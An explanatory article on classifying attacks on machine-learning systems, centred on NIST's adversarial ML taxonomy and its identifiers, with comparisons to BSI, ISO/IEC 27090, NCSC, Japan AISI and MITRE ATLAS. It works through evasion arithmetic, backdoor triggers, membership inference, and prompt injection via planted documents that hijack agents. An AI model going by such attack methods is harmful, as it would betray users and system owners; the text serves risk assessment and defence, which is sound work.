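# Classifying attacks on machine-learning systems and assessing their risk in use: taxonomies, standards and audits

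## The basics of attack taxonomies, decision boundaries and AI standards

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns or decides, and of defences against them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early cases to spam filters and worm detectors in the 2000s. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make neural networks and simpler models misclassify their inputs, and researchers have since attacked face recognition, speech transcription, malware detection and chatbots. More than 11,354 papers on the subject appeared online between 2021 and July 2024, too many for anyone to read. Attack taxonomies help organise this literature by naming each kind of attack and showing how it relates to the others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency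 of the US Department of Commerce, published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as a common language for later standards and practice guides.

Someone who runs a model, or has to approve one, needs to know how much harm such attacks are likely to do to that system in use, and they can't learn this from an attack's name.

### A classifier with two features

In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples, which for many models are labelled with the correct answers. In deployment, the trained model receives new, unlabelled inputs and returns predictions. Predictive models classify or estimate, whereas generative models produce content. Most predictive models learn only a decision boundary, which is a surface in the space of possible inputs where the output changes from one class to another.

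With two features the boundary is easy to draw. Take an invented spam filter that counts the suspicious words and the links in a message. Training has given it this rule:

score = 3 × words + 4 × links − 25

A message with a positive score goes to the junk folder. On a graph with the number of suspicious words on one axis and the number of links on the other, each message is a point. The points that score zero form a straight line, which is the decision boundary. A message with 7 suspicious words and 6 links scores 21 + 24 − 25 = 20, so it lies on the junk side.

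*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2015), which presents a widely cited method of attack, starts from the case of a straight boundary. The classifier's robustness at a point is then the distance from the point to the line, and the smallest change that reaches the line runs perpendicular to it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) identifies this calculation as the ordinary point-to-line formula, which divides the score by the length of the weight vector. Here the score is 20 and the weights are 3 and 4, so the vector's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the sender would have to move the point at least 20 / 5 = 4 units to reach the line.

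*Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the change as minus the score, divided by the squared length of the weights, times the weights. That is −20/25 × (3, 4), or 2.4 fewer words and 3.2 fewer links. The message then has 4.6 words and 2.8 links and scores zero. A change in any other direction would have to be larger to reach the line. A sender who cut only links would have to remove 5, and one who cut only words would have to remove almost 7.

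DeepFool makes the change slightly larger than needed to reach the line, so that the input crosses it. In the example, multiplying the change by 1.02 lowers the score to −0.4, and the message reaches the inbox.

Three things complicate this picture, and all of them matter to anyone who later reads a distance in a test report.

- Nobody can delete 2.4 words. The shortest edit in whole numbers that crosses the line removes 3 words and 3 links, with a length of about 4.24 and a new score of −1. Real systems have harder constraints than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe work on network traffic and phishing detection in which methods borrowed from images produced inputs that could not exist.
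- The distance of 4 treats a word and a link as equally costly to remove and adds the changes up in the Euclidean way. Measure by the largest change to any single feature instead, another common choice, and the same message is about 2.86 from the line.
- A neural network's boundary is curved. DeepFool replaces it with a straight approximation at the current point, steps to that, and repeats until the label changes. The truly smallest change must meet the real boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's changes do not always do so. The length it returns is therefore an upper limit. A shorter way across may exist, in which case the model is weaker than the test suggests.

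### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

The edited message, with 4 suspicious words and 3 links, is an adversarial example. The NIST taxonomy's glossary defines the term as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. The glossary doesn't limit the size of the change, although the main text describes adversarial examples as similar to the original by some measure of distance. The glossary's broader definition is safer for assessing risk, because a fraudster has no reason to keep the change small if nobody inspects the message.

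Changing an input in this way is called evasion, and it leaves the model's decision boundary where it is. Poisoning moves the boundary itself. For example, a spammer who slipped enough junk messages labelled "legitimate" into the training data could shift the boundary until the filter let the original message into the inbox unchanged.

How easily an attacker can cross the decision boundary depends on their knowledge of the system and their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, and could do the arithmetic above on paper. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. A spammer with a test account, for example, could delete one link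 at a time until a message got through.

Vassilev and colleagues consider white-box assumptions very strong but justify them as a way to test against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

In practice, attackers may not use the geometry of decision boundaries. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector whose operators passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, which needed no optimisation method.

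### Risk, and why a name does not measure it

*Article 3*, the definitions page in the European Commission's online guide to the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. NIST similarly defines it as the extent to which an event threatens a system or organisation, and how severe the outcome would be. Neither definition specifies how to calculate risk from these two parts.

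An attack can be likely but do little harm. The invented spam filter is easy to evade, and spammers have a strong incentive to try, but the result is only a nuisance. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists email spam filters among the applications that present no particular risk.

The NIST taxonomy's pages on real-world evasion cover both fraud and research demonstrations, so readers can learn little about an attack from the label alone. Several US state agencies used the face recognition service ID.me to check people who claimed unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud scheme. The pages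 also describe evasion of malware detectors, including a product of the security company Cylance. Researchers carried out those attacks as demonstrations, and no attacks in the wild resulted.

Both attacks are classed as evasion, but an assessor cannot tell from that label how they differ in practice. Thousands of people were attempting the first, and money was at stake. Nobody outside research had attempted the second, although malware that slipped into a hospital's network might do far more damage than a false benefit claim. Even the ID.me figures are not enough to estimate risk. The 80,000 attempts are only those the company noticed, with no count of how many succeeded, and the 2.5 million dollars is the size of one alleged scheme.

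### Four kinds of document

Organisations that want to manage such risks will find many official documents, and can easily look in one for something that only another provides. The spam filter example illustrates how these documents differ.

A taxonomy only names and classifies attacks. For example, a reader can use one to classify the removal of three words and three links as evasion. A risk assessment method estimates harm, so its user has to work out how many senders will try the edit over a year, how many messages will get through and how much harm each one does to the people who receive it. A control catalogue lists safeguards to choose from, which for the filter might include retraining on edited messages or capping test submissions. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is such a catalogue for information systems in general. An audit criterion sets out what an organisation must show, such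 as a dated record that somebody tested the filter against edited messages and acted on the result.

One publication can serve more than one of these purposes. The NIST taxonomy also describes mitigations and their limits, so parts of it read like a catalogue. However, Vassilev and colleagues say it "deliberately leaves aside" the question of how organisations should decide about building and using AI systems, given the attacks and the imperfect defences. They also do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Citing the taxonomy therefore does not prove that an organisation has assessed its risk.

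### Who issues them, and with what force

Some national bodies, such as NIST, are government agencies that do research and publish their own guidance. Others, such as Estonia's EVS, are national standards bodies. Part of EVS's work is to issue European standards under its own label, so EN 18286 becomes EVS-EN 18286 in Estonia. The main international publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write their AI standards jointly. Europe has three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that support the AI Act.

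The obligations a document creates depend more on its status than on its publisher. Voluntary guidance creates none. The NIST taxonomy, for example, includes a footnote stating that it sets no legal standard and does not have the force of law. A certifiable standard is also voluntary in itself, but it lists requirements so that an outside body can check whether an organisation meets them and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, is the usual example. Its certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not how well any one model resists attack.

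A harmonised standard has a legal effect that the other two lack. According to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks one or more of the three European organisations to develop a standard, then reviews it. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a presumption of conformity, which means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that authorities presume whoever follows it complies with the part of the law it covers. A company may still prove compliance without following the standard.

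Drafting normally includes a public enquiry, open to national members and other stakeholders, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure for AI that allows the vote to be skipped after a positive enquiry. The committee then addresses any comments in the next version, so early AI standards are likely to be revised.

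StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* describes a draft European technical report that explains how the AI Act standards fit together. The report will contain no requirements or guidance, and following it will not create a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 is the first standard to be adopted, published and cited by the Commission for the AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems, chiefly high-risk ones, meaning those that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month and described it as one of the first parts of a wider set that will also cover risk management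 and cybersecurity. The Commission's decision to cite the standard took effect on 14 October, and providers that follow it have had a presumption of conformity only since then. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) ties that presumption to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management.

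## Classifying an attack with the NIST taxonomy

People have to specify an attack before they can assess it, and the NIST taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) gives them a way to do so. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also give most kinds of attack an identifier that people can cite in a test report or contract. Evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022, or .022 for short.

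These five dimensions work well as a procedure, although NIST doesn't present them as one. It makes sense to start with the type of system, because it determines which goals and capabilities are on the list.

### From system type to attacker's knowledge

Predictive AI and generative AI each have their own chapter and their own part of the index. Most systems clearly belong to one or the other, but language models used as classifiers, for example to label customer reviews as positive or negative, are harder to place. Vassilev and colleagues mention sentiment analysis as a predictive task for a generative model, and they note that many attacks on predictive systems also apply to generative ones. However, the generative part of the index has no entry for evasion. If a reviewer rewords a complaint until the model labels it positive, the assessor has to use .022 from the predictive part. If the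 reviewer adds an instruction to answer "positive", the closest entry is indirect prompt injection, .015.

The next step is to identify the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, which may be long before anyone notices the damage. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker may control some of the data or labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. Evasion and privacy attacks happen after deployment.

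Training can continue after a system goes live, which can mislead people who are classifying an attack. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations in real time. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which was also learning continuously. Both were poisoning attacks on systems already in use. In all the real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attack came after the model's first release.

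One company may pre-train a generative AI model on web data and others fine-tune it for particular jobs, so the assessor also has to work out whose training the attacker could reach.

The attacker's goal is the property of the system that they want to break. Predictive AI has three of these, and generative AI adds a fourth:

- Availability breakdown (.01): other people can't get timely and reliable service from the system.
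- Integrity violation (.02): the system performs wrongly, in a way that suits the attacker.
- Privacy compromise (.03): the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data or the model, or information that the model can reach.
- Misuse enablement (.04), for generative AI only: the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

Privacy has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes the theft of a model's weights or design, which security specialists would normally call a breach of confidentiality. Misuse is also a broad category. The techniques for defeating a chatbot's restrictions are often the same whatever the user wants from it, so Vassilev and colleagues do not divide them by purpose. A prompt that gets a chatbot to swear and one that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent both come under .018.

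After the goal, the assessor lists what the attacker must be able to do. There are six capabilities for predictive AI:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or changes training examples.
- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Testing data control: the attacker changes the inputs that the deployed model receives.
- Label limit: the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples they tamper with.
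- Source code control: the attacker changes the code of the learning algorithm, including any third-party libraries.
- Query access: the attacker can try out inputs, like the spammer with a test account.

Unlike the other items on this list, label limit is a restriction on the attacker. In malware detection, for example, anyone can upload a file to a shared threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures, not the uploader, supply the label. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label attacks.

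For generative AI the list has four entries:

- Training data control, as above.
- Query access, which varies with how many settings the attacker can adjust and how much detail the system returns.
- Resource control: the attacker changes documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while in use.
- Model control, which may come through a public fine-tuning service or openly released weights.

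The attacker's capabilities are the easiest of the five dimensions to check against a particular system. An assessor can find out who can upload documents, submit queries or change the code, and set aside attacks that need access no outsider has.

The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge, which can be white-box, gray-box or black-box. A white-box attacker's knowledge includes the system's defences. A gray-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or know the whole model but not its training data. Only evasion has a separate identifier for black-box attacks, .025, so for any other attack the assessor has to record the attacker's knowledge in words.

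### Three attacks classified

The five dimensions give the following results for a disguise that defeats face recognition, a poisoned document in a retrieval system, and a membership-inference attack.

| | Disguise | Poisoned document | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Generative | Predictive in most research |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Usually integrity | Privacy |
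| Capability | Testing data control, often with query access | Resource control | Query access |
| Knowledge | White-box to black-box | White-box to black-box | Usually black-box |
| Identifier | .022, or .025 if black-box | .015, with .027 for the effect | .033 |

#### A disguise at a face check

A person in front of a camera has testing data control because they control the model's input. One of the first attacks of this kind used printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as another person. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the frames among white-box attacks because the attackers used the model itself to calculate the design. The man who wore wigs to get past ID.me probably knew nothing about its model, so black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) fits his attack better.

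The same accessory can also be used in a different attack, backdoor poisoning (.023). Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems so that ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings act as triggers. The attacker adds the object to some training images and gives those images a label of their choice. The model learns to associate the object with the label, and later misclassifies faces that appear with it. If the attacker could not change the labels, the attack is classified as .021 instead.

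A guard watching the camera would see a person in sunglasses in either attack. To choose between evasion (.022) and a backdoor (.023), an assessor needs to know where the training images came from and who could have altered them. The choice also affects the remedy, since training on more disguised faces may help against evasion, whereas a backdoor calls for inspecting the training data and the model.

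#### A poisoned document in a retrieval system

A retrieval-augmented generation system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model receives these passages through the same channel as its instructions. An attacker who can get a document into the collection can therefore influence the answers without using the system. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom, in which a single crafted document achieved several objectives.

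The NIST taxonomy calls planting a document in a retrieval collection "knowledge base poisoning". The name is misleading, because the taxonomy's glossary reserves "poisoning attacks" for interference with a model during training, and the planted document doesn't change the model's parameters. The assessor should therefore classify the attack as indirect prompt injection (.015), not data poisoning (.013). If a developer later copies the same document into a training set, the assessor should record two attacks.

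The section on knowledge base poisoning also has the identifier .027, which stands for "misaligned outputs" in the index. So the code describes the attack's effect rather than its method, and other effects have their own codes. A document that makes the model forward private emails falls under .039, which covers compromising connected resources. One that gets the model to coax personal details out of the user falls under .036.

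Some poisoned documents fit even .015 poorly. Suppose somebody adds a page with a false refund policy to a company's help files. The page contains no instructions, and a chatbot that repeats the policy is using the files as its owner intended. Vassilev and colleagues still treat poisoning a knowledge base as a form of indirect prompt injection, and .015 with .027 remains the closest match. An assessor should also note that the page was false, because a filter that looks for instructions would not catch it.

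#### Membership inference

In a membership-inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One of the most efficient and widely used methods relies on loss, a measure of the model's error on an example. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so the attacker guesses that a record was among them if its loss is below a fixed threshold, such as the average training loss.

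Suppose a hypothetical model that predicts diagnoses has an average training loss of 0.05. A common measure of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02, which is below the average, so the attacker guesses that the patient was in the training data. If the probability is 0.80, the loss is 0.22, which is above the average, so the attacker guesses that the patient was not in the training data.

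Either guess may be wrong. An easy case, for example, can have a low loss even though the model never saw it in training. Some researchers therefore adjust the threshold for each record. Others train "shadow" models, sometimes thousands of them, which imitate the target. They know which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can learn how members and non-members differ. Vassilev and colleagues report that the simple threshold and the shadow-model method achieve similar precision when the attacker can tolerate wrongly identifying only a few non-members as members.

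Membership inference has the identifier .033 regardless of the method or consequences. Learning that a record was in the training data reveals a diagnosis if the data came from a study of people with a rare disease, but almost nothing if it came from a public list of company addresses.

Three other attacks are easy to confuse with this one. Reconstruction (.032) recovers the contents of training records. Property inference (.034) reveals something about the whole training set, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. Attribute inference, which has no identifier, uses partial knowledge of a record to infer a sensitive detail.

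### Attacks with several entries

An identifier does not always indicate the attacker's goal. Prompt injection (.018) appears in the index under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because one technique can serve all four goals. Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three. Backdoor poisoning appears under integrity for predictive AI, and under both integrity and privacy for generative AI.

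An attack's number in the taxonomy does not reliably show the attacker's goal. The middle digit often matches the heading, as with .022 under .02. But the index also lists clean-label poisoning, numbered .012, under integrity, and a reader going by the digit might take it for an availability attack. An assessor who records only the number leaves out the goal, and therefore what the attack could do to the system's users.

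Model poisoning has the opposite problem, because one name covers three identifiers. For example, several hospitals might train a shared model without pooling their records, by each sending updates to a central server that combines them. If an attacker takes over one hospital's computer and sends updates that make the shared model worse for everyone, the identifier is .011. If the updates make the model misread only scans that contain a hidden trigger, it is .026. If the hospitals instead bought a model that somebody had tampered with at the supplier, it is .051.

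The codes .011 and .026 record different goals, which matters to the hospitals because an attack on availability (.011) usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, while a model with a hidden trigger (.026) can look normal until the trigger appears. The code .051 falls under the index's fifth heading, supply chain attacks (.05), and records how the tampering reached the hospitals rather than its goal. A purchased model with a hidden trigger therefore needs both .026 and .051. For generative AI, the index lists model poisoning only as .051, so the assessor has to describe the goal separately.

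### Errors and gaps in the index

The identifiers .016 and .017 appear in the text of the taxonomy but not in its printed index. Code .016 labels the heading for availability attacks by indirect prompt injection, which include hidden instructions that stop a chatbot from using its search function or make it swap characters in the text it retrieves so that later software steps fail. Code .017 marks one technique, in which a document tells the model to carry out a slow task before answering.

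Other mismatches are less obvious. The index lists .037 under privacy as "training data attacks", but the passage with that code is about attacks during training and discusses data and model poisoning. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals, appears in the text and the glossary without an identifier. An assessor can at best name it and add .04, the general code for misuse.

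Since 3 June 2025, the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a planning note about an error on page x, which NIST intends to correct in a future revision. Page x is the first of the two index pages. It contains all the predictive entries and the generative availability list, where .016 and .017 would belong. The note gives only the page number, so the error may be something other than these two codes. Anyone putting an identifier into a contract should first check the list of potential updates that accompanies the note.

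These details matter because NIST wants people to build on the index. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides for a software supply-chain forum, says the index should help industry develop compliance-checking products. A product that took its list of valid codes from the printed index would reject .016 and .017. For now, the safest citation gives the edition, the identifier, the name of the attack and the goal, for example "NIST AI 100-2 E2025, NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise".

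### Editions from 2019 to 2025

Citing the edition matters because the taxonomy has changed. NIST published an early version as draft IR 8269 in October 2019 but never finalized it. The report by Vassilev and colleagues replaced that draft. NIST released the report as a public draft on 8 March 2023 and approved the final version of that edition on 2 January 2024. The final version is still labelled E2023, so "the 2023 edition" and "the 2024 edition" usually mean the same document.

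NIST published the current edition in March 2025, announcing that it had updated and restructured the section on generative AI and added the index. Assessments that rely on the January 2024 edition therefore have no index to cite. Vassilev's slides also list agents, supply chain attacks and benchmark datasets among the new material.

The 2025 edition also renames one of the attacker's goals for generative AI from "abuse" to "misuse", although "abuse" still appears among the keywords on its opening pages. The two terms may not be defined the same way, so it helps to check the definitions when comparing an assessment based on the January 2024 edition with a newer one.

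In a short section on agents, Vassilev and colleagues explain that an agent is open to the same attacks as the model inside it, including direct and indirect prompt injection. Its tools add to the danger, because an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to run code or send data out of the organisation. They describe security research on agents as still in its early stages. They give agents no identifiers of their own, so a hijacked agent that empties a customer database can have the same identifier, .015, as a chatbot that gives a bad summary of a web page.

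No later edition or draft appears to exist. At the release in March 2025, NIST said it planned to update the report every year, and Vassilev's slides already had a line for the next edition. However, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still listed E2025 in January 2026, and the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues named no successor on 13 November 2026. The taxonomy therefore does not cover attacks that researchers discovered after early 2025, and an assessor has to look for these elsewhere.

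### What the taxonomy leaves to others

Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Their taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model, such as a server break-in, to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. It also excludes failures without an attacker. For example, it has no entry for a face check that rejects a genuine customer because of poor lighting, even though this may harm the customer as much as tampering would.

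Attacks on machine learning are hard to separate from ordinary cybersecurity attacks. Developers often download a finished model as a file, and Vassilev notes that several common file formats allow hidden code to run as soon as a program loads the model. He includes this attack in his slides on adversarial machine learning, although it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned and so would seem to belong to ordinary cybersecurity. The taxonomy also describes supply-chain model poisoning (.051) in terms of "malicious code", and its model extraction category (.031) includes methods that read a model's parameters from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

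Two competent assessors could disagree about how to classify such cases, but that does little harm if someone assesses them. The greater danger is that nobody does, because the machine-learning team leaves the malicious file to the security team, which regards anything inside a model as the machine-learning team's job.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss risk for about a page, in section 4.2.5. They leave decisions about acceptable risk to each organisation and refer readers to other work, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and draft NIST guidance for developers on the misuse of their models. They also mention two risk profiles for generative AI, one from NIST and one from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which relate particular risks to NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework.

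Most defences against these attacks are empirical. People adopt them because they seem to work, but nobody has proved that they will hold. Some theoretical results are discouraging. According to one that Vassilev and colleagues cite, if a model has any probability of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would then always leave some prompt that can produce it.

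A test with no successful attacks is therefore not evidence that the risk is zero. However, the result is about whether such a prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before deployment therefore remains useful, because it can close many routes and make an attack too hard for would-be attackers to be willing or able to attempt.

How much effort attackers will make depends on what they stand to gain, which varies from one system to another. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that an organisation that relies on a model for high-stakes decisions may need measures beyond adversarial testing. For prompt injection, for example, they advise assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting in advance what the model can reach.

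## How other standards bodies and agencies classify attacks

The NIST taxonomy starts with the type of AI system. Other public bodies start with what an attack does to a model, the safeguards developers need at each stage of a project, or the attacker's technical method. Security teams also use catalogues from outside standards bodies and agencies, which list the steps of an intrusion or the most serious weaknesses. All of these documents are advisory, so an organisation can often choose between them, and its choice affects what its risk assessment is likely to miss.

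### Lists of attack types

*Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of neural networks by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), has one of the simplest schemes, with three groups: evasion attacks, poisoning and backdoor attacks, and privacy attacks. It also covers defences against each group and gives best practice for certifying and verifying neural networks, which is useful to someone who has to approve a model.

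BSI's *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023) introduces developers to the most relevant attacks and possible defences. BSI does not claim that the guide is comprehensive, so a developer who has dealt with everything in it may still have missed an important attack.

BSI's three groups are easy to remember, but BSI defines them all by what happens to the model. This makes it hard to place an attack that does its damage elsewhere, such as in a mailbox.

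ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard on security threats to AI systems, for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard's stated aim is to describe threats, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them, so it offers guidance rather than requirements like those in ISO/IEC 42001.

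ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, and gives about a page of advice on each, according to a commentary on the independent website ISO27001security.

The annexes sort the attacks in other ways. Annex A maps them to the life cycle and to assets, which should help an organisation that already keeps an inventory of its models and training data. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, which the NIST taxonomy mostly leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. Annex C covers federated learning, the kind of shared training that the hospitals in the earlier example used.

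The commentary also notes gaps in the standard, which concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. The standard covers threats that concern the system's owner, but not those that concern its users or third parties.

An assessor has to fill both gaps by identifying what access the attacker already has and who the attack could harm. An employee who deliberately mislabels training data uses the same method as an outsider who poisons the data, but already has the access an outsider would need to obtain. If a fraudster gets past a bank's face check, the account holder may suffer more than the bank.

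Sources may also define similar labels differently, so definitions need checking before two labels are treated as equivalent. ISO27001security describes evasion as misleading an algorithm with crafted "training or prompt inputs", but NIST classifies tampering with training inputs as poisoning. The wording may be the commentator's own, but an assessor who relied on it could look for the attack at the wrong stage of the life cycle.

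### Safeguards by stage of the life cycle

*Principles for the security of machine learning*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is guidance for people who develop, deploy or operate machine learning. It groups safeguards, rather than attacks, by stage. The stages are prerequisites; requirements and development; deployment; operation with continual learning; and end of life. DataGuidance's *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles* dates the first version to August 2022 and the update to 22 May 2024.

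The same safeguard can appear at several stages. The NCSC lists "Minimise an adversary's knowledge" under prerequisites, deployment and end of life. A company that runs a spam filter might apply this by first keeping the filter's design out of its conference talks, then hiding the score from senders, and finally destroying old copies of the model.

A list of attacks on working models can easily overlook the last stage of the life cycle, retirement. Vassilev and colleagues cover the stages from design and training through deployment, but a retired model can still help an attacker. If a company's new spam filter resembles its old one, a spammer with a discarded copy of the old one can test messages on it for as long as they like without the company seeing any queries.

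The principles also cover suppliers, development infrastructure and record-keeping, which a list of attacks on a model would normally leave out. But an assessor can't use them to name an attack that has just happened. Someone filing an incident under "Design for security" would have to choose between several stages, and a colleague could not tell from the entry what the attacker had done.

The NCSC has also published a paper on adversarial attacks. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* describes it as a framework and common language for threat modelling and collaboration on AI security. The NCSC argues that machine-learning systems are more exposed than traditional software because of their rapid development, unusual architectures, large models and widespread use of open-source components.

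The NCSC's guidelines for secure AI system development, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, define adversarial machine learning more broadly, as exploiting fundamental vulnerabilities in machine-learning components, including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. Tampering with a software package could fall within this definition even if the attacker knew nothing about statistics. The guidelines' examples of effects are worse classification or regression, unauthorised actions by users, and extraction of sensitive information about the model.

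### Methods and impacts

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) tries to avoid the overlapping entries in NIST's index. Three of its researchers, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), object in *Securing AI Systems* that indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) describe identical attacks with different objectives. They argue that such overlaps can make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners.

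They solve this by naming each attack after its technical method and recording its impact separately. For example, they use "prompt injection" for attacks that others call jailbreaks, because "jailbreak" describes one result, getting past a safeguard, and the same method could also leak a customer's data.

Japan AISI applies this approach in its current guide. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) is the second edition, published in April 2026, and replaces one from March 2025. It has 12 types of attack, lettered A to L, on four attack surfaces:

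- Training, which includes datasets and the programs that train the model.
- The model itself, including its files, its weights and the memory it runs in.
- Inputs, which include prompts, sensor readings and any documents the model consults.
- Outputs, such as labels, scores and generated text.

The guide then links these attacks to 15 impacts, most of which fall under confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional aims of information security. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, and the other two are close to the NIST goals of the same names. For each link, the guide gives the capability the attacker needs and the kinds of model on which researchers have demonstrated the attack.

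Data poisoning shows why the separation is useful. Its best-known impact is a model that malfunctions, but Japan AISI also links it to leaks of training data and to failed unlearning, in which a model does not properly forget records that its owner has tried to delete. An assessor who considered only the name of the attack might test the model's accuracy and miss the other two impacts.

Kiribuchi and colleagues also include a table listing the attacks that could cause each impact, which suits readers who know what harm they fear but not the names of the attacks. A company worried about the cost of computing, for example, would find energy-latency attacks (inputs that make a model do an unusual amount of computation) and model poisoning.

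Some of Japan AISI's 12 types fill gaps in NIST's index. Fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier in the index, but type J, post-training model manipulation, includes harmful fine-tuning. Type I, code injection, covers hidden code that runs when someone loads or uses a model. Type K, side-channel attacks, covers spying on or interfering with the hardware, for example by reading traces that a language model leaves in a processor's cache.

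In the new type L, knowledge poisoning, an attacker makes a model malfunction by planting data in a collection that the model consults. This type fits the false refund policy in the previous section better than .015 does, because the planted page contains no instructions.

The guide also has limits. Japan AISI excludes the theft of a model through a weakness in a network device, since the thief doesn't interfere with the model's training, inference, inputs or outputs. Kiribuchi and colleagues add that the system diagram behind their scheme does not fit federated learning. For the second edition, Japan AISI reviewed papers from four security conferences held in 2025 and included 64 of them. If an attack type has many papers, researchers have therefore studied it a lot, but real attackers may rarely use it.

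### The steps of an intrusion

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a public knowledge base run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE based it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers everything from a public query service to full knowledge of the model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares an attack for a particular target.

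An invented attack on a company's malware detector shows how the steps fit together.

1. In Reconnaissance, the attacker reads the company's research papers and blog posts to find out what sort of model it uses.
2. In Resource Development, they download a public model with a similar design.
3. In AI Attack Staging, they train a copy of the detector and adjust a malicious file until the copy accepts it.
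4. In Initial Access, they get the file into the company's network, perhaps as an email attachment.
5. In Defense Evasion, the file gets past the real detector.
6. In Credential Access and Lateral Movement, they steal a password and move to other machines.
7. In Collection and Exfiltration, they gather data and send it out.

Real intruders may skip steps or return to earlier ones, and the numbers in ATLAS's identifiers do not give the order.

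NIST would classify this attack as evasion, which describes steps 3 and 5. The other steps matter in assessing risk because the company could interrupt the attack at several of them, even if its detector is easy to fool. For example, it could publish less about the model or make stolen passwords harder to use.

MITRE and NIST use the word "evasion" differently. MITRE defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. The reworded complaint that a sentiment model labels positive is evasion under NIST's definition, but it does not belong under MITRE's tactic, because the model isn't there to detect intruders.

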